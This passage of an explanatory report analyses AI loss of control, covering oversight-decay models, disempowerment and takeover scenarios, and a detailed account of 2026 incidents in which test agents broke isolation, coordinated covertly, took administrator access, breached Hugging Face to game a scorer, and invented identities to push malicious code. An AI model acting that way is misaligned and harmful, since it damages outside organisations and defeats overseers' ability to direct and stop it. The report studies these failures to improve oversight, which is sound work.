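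p(next) = p − 0.1(1 − p) + 0.02

Here 1 − p is the share that people miss, 0.1 sets how much damage the missed breaches do, and 0.02 is the repair. The share cannot go below 0 or above 1.

If people catch 80% of breaches, the damage is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The repair exactly cancels it, so p stays at 0.80. This value is a tipping point, because if p is above or below it, the gap grows by 10% each period.

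| Period | Share caught, starting from 0.85 | Share caught, starting from 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 29 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The two organisations start ten percentage points apart, but one has complete oversight after about 15 periods and the other has almost none after about 29. No single period looks decisive. In the first period, the share of breaches that the failing organisation catches falls from 75% to 74.5%, a change that its managers might not be able to measure. The largest drop, about seven points, comes at the end, when little oversight is left.

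Delay makes recovery harder. At the start, a one-off improvement of just over five points would carry the failing organisation past the tipping point. After ten periods it would need about 13 points, and after twenty about 34. Its managers may not realise this, because they can count only the breaches they catch.

The model is too optimistic in that p stays at 1 once it gets there. Leveson's account suggests that a long run without failures would lead people to neglect the repairs. If the repairs stopped altogether, the tipping point would rise to 1, and a single missed breach would start a decline.

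### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a vicious cycle across a whole civilisation. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. A government funded by its workers' taxes has a reason to educate them. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and runs the security forces, governments depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. The researchers compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which can more easily ignore their citizens.

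This can happen even if no AI system seeks power. Companies that insist on human decisions may lose business to companies that do not, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. The group uses the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

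Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments may fail to restrain companies, and voters may fail to restrain governments, because a remedy in one part of society can shift the burden to another. For example, if a government taxed the profits from AI and paid everyone an income, people would have money to live on, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

This argument explains how people could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. An analyst who diagrammed only one company would miss this risk. But the comparison with oil states supports only a tendency. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. This suggests that the institutions people build before AI revenue arrives may matter a great deal.

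### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or irreversible decline. Under the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources it needs for its goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse.

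Her example of accumulative risk is set in 2040. Years of manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and job losses have left people distrustful and markets fragile. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own crises to work together. Regional conflicts turn into larger wars. The attack does so much damage because society has already lost much of its ability to correct itself.

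The toy model can show the same effect. If a crisis cuts the share of breaches an organisation catches by 0.06, an organisation at 0.95 falls to 0.89 and recovers. One at 0.85 falls to 0.79, just below the tipping point, and begins a long decline, even though it was improving a week earlier.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but most economies recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

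Her accumulative scenario ends in a disaster that everyone would notice, whereas the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe might look like prosperity. A government watching for blackouts and market crashes could miss it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest measuring human influence itself, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

### Control inversion

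Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, uses the term "control inversion" for AI coming to control the people who were supposed to control it. Aguirre argues, in a passage quoted by the newsletter Import AI, that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it will increasingly "absorb power" instead of giving it to users as a tool does. If he is right, a country that races to build superintelligence in order to dominate its rivals will defeat its own purpose.

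Oversight could start to weaken because of the difference in speed between an AI system and its supervisors. A system might also interfere with the check that verifies who is giving an order, and then treat its real supervisor as an imposter, an example Barrett and colleagues take from Aguirre.

In an earlier essay, Keep the Future Human, Aguirre writes that people may either lose control to AI or cede it, which is close to the distinction between active and passive loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on the passive kind, and their argument, unlike Aguirre's, does not depend on superintelligence.

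### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers. He expects some people to organise against AI and others, whose jobs depend on it, to defend it. His example of resistance is the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and he adds that the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and may be better at organising. The results may differ between the United States, Europe and China because their institutions differ.

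This criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, but expect these to lose their force because employers could replace strikers with AI and governments could use AI to predict and prevent unrest. But Jedlička is right that nobody can predict from the technology alone how soon or how strongly people will resist. If they resist while employers and governments still need them, they may succeed. His own example, the loom-breakers, is not very encouraging, since he accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived.

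In the toy model, resistance would mean more repairs as failures mount. Suppose the public responds to missed breaches with extra repairs of 0.04(1 − p). The tipping point then falls from 0.80 to about 0.67, and the organisation that started at 0.75 recovers. However, people can respond only to failures they find out about.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason for optimism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of an AI method, its development into a product, and its spread through society. The spread may require companies to reorganise and laws to change, and it is particularly slow where mistakes are dangerous. Hospital systems for predicting sepsis have often failed in real use, and unusual situations on the road have delayed self-driving cars.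 According to *Prospect*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform most fields.

Narayanan also told O'Reilly in 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7% of its paying users, had been using its reasoning models on a given day. So people may ignore a capability they already have, but a company can change that overnight by making the new model the default.

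Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that a more capable system is automatically more powerful. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish considers this the central disagreement. People who expect superintelligence tend to assume that capability brings power, so they focus on keeping control of the AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor focus instead on the institutions, incentives and rules that determine what a system may do. Sourbut does too, but he thinks AI could weaken those institutions.

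Narayanan and Kapoor's critics reject several parts of their argument. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that control will be sufficient without alignment. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson admires Narayanan and Kapoor's essay but counters that AI might learn to improve itself in a rapid cycle. Narayanan doubts that even this kind of AI would be adopted quickly.

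The findings on sepsis and self-driving cars are good evidence about hospitals and roads, but weaker evidence about an AI company using its own system for research, where there are no patients or pedestrians to protect and no outside customers to persuade. The research route that worries Sourbut requires only a few companies to adopt AI quickly. Slow adoption would not refute Kulveit and colleagues either, because they already assume gradual change. It would give institutions more time, but that would help only if they used it.

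Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as "normal" technology, which makes their position sound more complacent than it is. They do not assume that institutions will adapt without effort. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they urge policymakers to invest heavily in resilience, which means spreading defences across society. They prefer this to limiting who can have advanced AI, because such limits depend on a single chokepoint. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they add that resilience also matters for diffuse risks.

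### Using AI to strengthen oversight

Sourbut thinks AI could also set off virtuous cycles. AI tools might help regulators keep up with a fast-moving industry and anticipate changes, so they could write rules sooner. Other tools could trace an action back to the AI system responsible, or help large groups debate and reach agreements. A personal assistant that worked only for its user could warn her that another system was trying to trick her. Automated research could produce better ways to inspect AI systems, including hardware that lets outsiders check what a company is doing without learning its secrets.

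Some of these tools have to be more trustworthy than the systems they watch. If a company uses copies of the same model to do work and to inspect it, a flaw in the model may affect both tasks. The tools also have to be ready in time, which Sourbut notes might depend on applying AI to the problem early. Kulveit and colleagues likewise propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests, but they warn that human review of AI decisions may come to depend on more AI. A regulator who uses an AI assistant but cannot check its work may work faster without gaining any control.

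### Where the two sides put different numbers

In the toy model, the tipping point is 1 minus the ratio of repair to damage. With a repair of 0.02 and a damage of 0.1, it is 0.80. If better tools doubled the repair to 0.04, the tipping point would fall to 0.60, and the organisation that started at 0.75 would recover. If missed breaches did twice as much damage, the tipping point would instead rise to 0.90, and even the organisation that started at 0.85 would fail.

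If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about resilience, each missed breach would do less damage and repair would be greater, because one failure would leave other defences standing. Kulveit and colleagues expect damage to spread from one part of society to another, and repair to shrink as people lose the influence they need to carry it out. Aguirre would add that some breaches could do so much damage that no later repair would matter. A model with a fixed damage rate cannot represent such breaches.

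They also disagree about how long a period lasts. Twenty-nine periods take more than two years if each lasts a month, and almost three decades if each lasts a year. Slow adoption lengthens the periods, but it does not move the tipping point unless people use the extra time to make repairs.

The starting value of p is also uncertain, but a company can try to measure its own by staging breaches without warning its monitoring staff and counting how many they catch. The result will probably be too high, since a capable AI system might hide its breaches better than the company's testers hide theirs.

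## The 2026 agent incidents described as control failures

Most AI incidents leave too little evidence for outsiders to work out where oversight failed. An exception is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026. Detailed accounts appeared on 26 August in a technical report by OpenAI and in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI for METR's report and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

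METR studied the agents, not OpenAI's safeguards or response, so OpenAI is the only source for what its staff saw and decided. METR's investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes, so some of METR's figures are rough.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on isolation to prevent harm. The agents should have had no access to the internet or to one another. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

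Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not solve a task looked for other ways to score well and discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

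| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | OpenAI's responders investigated an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests |
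| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and made the incident public |

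The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one machine to administrator access across several clusters of computers in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers and reject any they had not earned. OpenAI ran no such check, so if METR is right, the agents attacked another company to get around an obstacle that did not exist.

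It is also unclear why the attack faded. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Neither account suggests that anyone at OpenAI stopped the attack on purpose.

### Whether it was loss of control

Under the EU Code, the test for loss of control is whether people lost the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI could not reliably direct these agents. METR reports that the agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness for each task, and that they went to enormous lengths to get around this. But OpenAI could still shut them down, and did so once it noticed a problem. The breach therefore counts as loss of control if losing any one of these abilities is enough. It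 probably does not count if people must lose all three, or if the event must also have a significant impact on the EU market. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the immediate consequences were limited.

The answer is clearer under the International AI Safety Report's wording. The agents arguably operated outside anyone's control for several days, but the breach does not qualify as loss of control because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. On Apollo's scale, it is most likely a Deviation, the mildest degree. To count as Bounded, it would have had to cost more than about $1.4 billion, and neither account describes damage that large.

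None of these tests accounts for the eleven days OpenAI took to detect a problem after its agents got back onto the internet. *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, published in *Eurasia Review*, proposes a test that does, under which control of an operation fails when the people responsible cannot prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions in the time available. By that standard, OpenAI lost control of this operation, though not permanently.

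People who commented publicly also disagreed. Booth's headline said that OpenAI had lost control, and he reported that observers considered this the first real-world loss-of-control scenario. In a blog post, OpenAI called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), denied that the agent had gone rogue and said it had cheated to do what OpenAI had asked.

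Other critics blame OpenAI. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability in OpenAI–Hugging Face*, argue that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour may overlook management's decisions and so give the company a defence. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further and says that the agents were not really hacking or cheating, because OpenAI had not restricted them properly.

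Nguyen and colleagues have a good point, since people at OpenAI chose the safeguards and decided to restart the tests. Higgins's claim fits the evidence less well, because METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. OpenAI's restrictions were too weak, and the agents also broke limits that OpenAI had told them about. An engineer who uses STAMP can accept both explanations.

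### Who knew what, and when

The staff who ran and monitored the tests were closest to the agents. Around 26 May, one team saw an agent using a message board and noticed unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and found agents exchanging messages through the shared service. By the end of 5 July, responders had evidence that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses it had found. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

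OpenAI's report documents these events, but assigning them to STPA categories requires inference. The advice of 27 June looks like a missing control action, because nobody stopped the test. In early July, OpenAI stopped its tests but restarted them too soon. The shutdown on 19 July came too late.

A faulty process model could explain the first two mistakes. OpenAI's staff seem to have thought the problem was a vulnerable piece of software, which they could repair, but they also had agents that had learned to misuse it. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some agents for probing systems outside their task, and that serious unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one training run. Agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had trained while the old one was in use, and rebuilding the service did not change what they had learned.

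OpenAI acted fairly quickly once the right alert arrived, and responders began stopping the tests on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the alert. If a similar alert had sounded when agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's machines, an equally fast response might have interrupted them before they gained their widest access. This suggests that OpenAI took longer to notice the danger than to act on it.

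The clearest gap in feedback was inside OpenAI, where the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had less information than their staff. OpenAI says that in early July these leaders did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet employees had seen such messages in May and June. OpenAI does not say in its report what its chief executive or board knew at the time. The company now plans to specify who may pause a test, isolate a system or contact a victim, so these responsibilities may have been unclear before.

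Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack without knowing which model had caused them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Patria.cz's *Autonomní agent AI se při bezpečnostním testu vymkl kontrole, uvedla OpenAI*, a Czech summary of Reuters reporting, adds that Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue had suspected one of the leading AI companies. Hugging Face could revoke the agents' access but could not switch them off.

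The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and said it had gone to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials and Hugging Face reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. They might have saved time by comparing evidence earlier, but OpenAI's report does not give the date when Hugging Face found the server's name.

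Public authorities probably knew the least. They depended on Hugging Face's report to law enforcement, which could not identify the source. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Reuters that AI companies and government evaluators needed ways to contain and monitor such agents and to warn victims, and that none yet existed. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries that a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had begun by November, after the harm was done. These inquiries may establish who was responsible.

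The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* describes a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order developers to shut down a dangerous system. This power would probably have been useless during the attack, because the secretary would not have known whose agents to shut down. Authorities would first need a rule requiring companies to report early signs of trouble, and staff who could interpret the reports.

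### Two contrasting cases

The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in its own tests that July, but responded faster. *Eurasia Review* reports that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents did things on the live internet that the institute had not authorised. One of them invented identities to win approval for malicious code it was trying to add to an open software project, but a human maintainer refused. On 28 July the institute detected unusual data transfers, and within an hour it had ended the runs and isolated the machines. It found no resulting harm.

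The comparison is not entirely fair to OpenAI. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they had no isolation to break, and it was supervising far fewer of them. The hour also covers only the time from detection to containment and leaves out any earlier misbehavior. The maintainer's refusal is more instructive because the maintainer was outside the institute and did not rely on its monitoring, so a failure of that monitoring would not have removed this safeguard.

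Notice took much longer to reach those affected in the Australian Medicare case. An agent accessed a portal for the country's public health insurance scheme on 18 June, and the government received notice 84 days later, on 10 September. Hugging Face, by comparison, learned whose agents had attacked it nine days after the attack began.

The dates do not show which part of the control loop was slow. A company might take 84 days to notice what an agent has done, or it might notice at once and spend 84 days deciding whether to tell anyone. Better monitoring would help with slow detection, and a legal deadline for reporting would help with slow disclosure. In the meantime, the Australian government could not investigate or protect the portal unless it discovered the access itself.

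### Pauses and repairs

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack, along with models derived from it. It said it would let work restart case by case, with restricted access, monitoring and review. In a control structure, such a pause is a corrective action that prevents further harm and gives people time to find out what went wrong, but it does not fix the problem.

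In early July, OpenAI paused its tests, repaired the software and restarted within days. The training pauses later in the year should also be judged by what had changed when work resumed. A two-day pause that settles who can stop a test may achieve more than a month-long pause that leaves staff unsure.

Some of OpenAI's planned changes address the gaps in its control structure. OpenAI is extending its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the warning is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This would make pausing the default, whereas the test on 27 June continued because nobody thought it was necessary to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

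*AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. OpenAI also intends to change how it trains its models, so that they are less likely to cheat or to exploit systems outside their task.

Information about incidents has also begun to reach the public sooner. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September and announced a system for reporting others. According to The Decoder, METR wants every AI company to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

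METR's experience shows the limits of voluntary investigations. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says the report explains any omission that matters to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions, but admits that, while drafting, it considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgements. A regulator with the legal power to demand records would not have this concern, because it would not depend on invitations.

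### Allowing for hindsight

The alert of 27 June is alarming in hindsight because the attack on Hugging Face followed on 11 July. Responders knew at the time that agents in a hacking test were scanning OpenAI's network and exchanging messages through the shared service, but they did not find evidence of the administrator takeover until 5 July. OpenAI does not say how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. If 99 out of 100 had, stopping the test every time would interrupt 99 harmless tests for each dangerous one. That might be worthwhile, but nobody can judge it without knowing how many of the alerts were harmless.

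The decision to resume testing on 7 July is easier to criticise because doing so relies less on hindsight. OpenAI already had evidence that its agents had taken over an internal service, and some of its employees knew that the agents were communicating. However, it had closed the weaknesses it knew about. The two decisions can be judged differently based on what each group knew at the time, although both came before the same disaster.

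OpenAI's claims about its new safeguards need similar caution. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Catching a kind of misbehaviour that the monitoring's designers had never seen would be stronger evidence that it works.

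Even so, examining the control structure is more useful to a company than deciding whether it lost control. The OpenAI and UK incidents would probably both fall into Apollo's mildest category, yet one institution contained its agents within an hour of detecting them, while the other missed several warnings first. OpenAI needed to get information from its responders to its leaders, and Hugging Face needed a way to find out whose agents were attacking it. Both companies had these needs whether or not the breach counts as "loss of control," and that label doesn't identify either one.

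It is much easier to draw the right diagram after an accident than before one. An analyst in June could have asked who had the authority to stop a test and whether warnings reached that person. The analyst would have found it harder to predict that hundreds of agents would work together. Barrett and colleagues left collusion between agents out of their framework, and an analyst who followed OpenAI's design would have drawn no lines between the agents.

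## Explaining loss of control to non-specialists

Most people heard about the incidents of 2026 from the news. A journalist has a headline, a photograph and a few hundred words to explain what an AI agent did and why it matters, and an expert briefing a politician may not have much more. Their audiences also already have their own ideas of what it means for a machine to get out of control.

### Robots from the cinema

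In late 2025 the European Commission gave contracts to METR and other specialists to help its regulators detect whether AI models were evading human oversight. The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* illustrated this news with the metal skull from the *Terminator* films and mentioned Skynet, the films' murderous computer network, in its first sentence. The article later reports soberly that experts disagree, but readers see the skull before they read about the contracts.

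Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, also thought of *Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). "People relate to that," he said. But he worried most that self-driving trucks would take his job.

Films help people imagine something that has never happened. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) agree in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, but think that films also make an AI takeover seem to belong with superhero villains. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that vivid stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

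In its work on warning signs, IST says that loss of control in 2026 "isn't about robots taking over" and describes a gradual erosion of human oversight. This is a good correction for anyone who expects killer robots, but it could lead people to dismiss the possibility of a sudden takeover, which some researchers do fear.

### What "going rogue" means

Some newspapers that used the phrase "going rogue" in September 2026 defined it. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, an agent goes rogue when it acts beyond the task it was asked to perform. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports a broader definition from Stuart Russell, that agents may go rogue when they take actions their instructions did not explicitly outline. Taken literally, Russell's definition would include most useful agents, since people use agents to avoid outlining every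 action.

Neither definition mentions intent, but the word "rogue" suggests it. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told Tuquero that sentience is not among the reasons an agent goes rogue. He gave the example of a model that follows a user's instructions even when they conflict with other expectations, such as not hacking into systems.

Writers can also introduce the idea of intent when they summarize someone else's argument. The Korea Times writes Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would seek "their own objectives". But the factory machine in Wiener's example pursued the objective its owner had given it.

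Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, argues that such language is convenient for AI companies, because people who believe that agents act autonomously will hold the companies less responsible. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that the agents in Anthropic's incidents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That description doesn't fit every incident. The UK AI Security Institute said that one of its agents, "without specific prompting", invented identities to get malicious code approved. A reporter can avoid both overstating an agent's autonomy and implying that it only followed instructions by writing that it "broke the limits of its task", which is nearly as short as "went rogue" and leaves the question of motive open.

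### One phrase for a gym class and a catastrophe

Tuquero's article describes both the attack on Hugging Face and an agent that a man had asked to book him a gym class. The gym agent booked classes several weeks further ahead than the rules were supposed to allow and removed another customer from the waiting list. Both agents did something unauthorised, so "rogue" fits both, but the word doesn't convey that the attack was far more serious.

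Reporters then had to relate these incidents to warnings about human extinction. The Korea Times described three kinds of danger in one article: criminals misusing AI, agents breaking into other organisations during tests, and a future AI that ends civilisation. It said the test incidents "seemed to reflect one of the biggest fears around AI", that the technology could cause an irreversible catastrophe or subjugate humanity. The key facts listed at the top of the article included the International AI Safety Report's caveats that current systems cannot yet cause a loss of control and that the risk is "unusually ambiguous". But in the main text, these caveats came well after the sentence that linked the incidents to catastrophe.

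The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), published in August, merged the two subjects more completely. It described the fear that Anthropic's Mythos models were too good at exploiting weaknesses in software, said "that fear has now become reality", and moved in the next sentence to a threat to humanity. Only the first fear had come true, but a reader could easily miss the change of subject.

Tuquero separated them further by putting larger dangers under their own heading. There, Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon said that agents could halt institutions people rely on or gain control of financial resources. An independent journalist with a large social media following described a scenario in which military agents launch nuclear strikes, and Tuquero labelled it hypothetical.

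### Alarms and percentages

Repeated warnings may lose their effect. Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, complains that stories about AI escaping control appear "every few weeks like clockwork", repeat what chief executives claim and play down the human failures behind each incident. The agents in these incidents did break into other companies, so the stories were not false alarms in the usual sense. But people who hear every month that AI has escaped control, and then find that everything still works, might reasonably pay less attention to the next warning.

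The polls do not show general fatigue. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which the share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. But people can be angry about AI in general and still ignore a particular warning.

Probabilities are also difficult to explain. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at 10%. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, has said that even a 1% risk of a takeover would be too much to accept for the sake of getting AI's benefits sooner, and in the same interview she told listeners that they should "freak out". Someone who thinks of 1% as almost nothing will find this reaction baffling.

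Barnes also offered a comparison that is easier to understand. She said that for someone young and healthy, an AI catastrophe might be the greatest risk of death in the next few years. If one in 1,000 healthy young adults dies each year, their ordinary risk over five years is about 0.5%, and a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe over the same period would be twice as large. The comparison helps readers see how large a 1% risk is, but it isn't evidence that the risk is 1%.

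### When "control" means checking

In French, *contrôle* can mean either power over something or an inspection of it. A *contrôleur* on a train, for example, checks tickets. The EU's AI Act requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems, which is *contrôle humain* in the French version. A French speaker who learns that an AI system is under *contrôle humain* may picture someone who checks its work but may not be able to stop it.

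*Perte de contrôle* is clearer because French speakers also use it when a car skids. The Czech headline about OpenAI's agent used an equally familiar idiom, *vymkl se kontrole* ("got out of hand"), although *kontrola* by itself often means a check. The ambiguity is therefore more likely to cause confusion when an official promises to keep control than when a newspaper reports a loss of control. A translator can avoid it by writing that people must be able to "stop or correct" the system.

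### What people tell pollsters

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported by the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans.

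Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. But the computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting for Quinnipiac, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. The headlines on other polls that month differed in tone. Landymore (2026) wrote about a Politico poll in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

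People can be concerned about loss of control over AI and still worry more about other problems. In polling described by the Foundation for American Innovation, American voters were somewhat more worried about AI disrupting the economy than about it falling out of human control. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which about 60% of people were concerned about loss of control, but also a June 2025 survey of five countries in which people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. That survey took place a year before the Hugging Face breach, so AI may rank higher now.

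It is also unclear what people mean when they say they fear losing control. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults, reported by Futurism, 67% believed that AI would have consequences "beyond our control". A worker who expects to lose her job could agree with that without imagining a machine that refuses to shut down. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who feared AI might become uncontrollable tended to worry more about misinformation and insufficient regulation. These polls are good evidence that people are uneasy, but not that they share the researchers' concerns.

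### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would sound alike.

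The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. The table gives the main effects of the extinction headlines. The adjusted p-value measures how easily chance could produce such a result, corrected for the large number of comparisons. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
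|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
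| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. In every group of the third study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

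This is strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least not immediately, but it doesn't show the effect of years of such coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the experiments don't show how extinction stories affect institutions. Ministers have limited time and research agencies have limited budgets, so either might neglect present harms even if the public does not.

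### Critics of takeover stories

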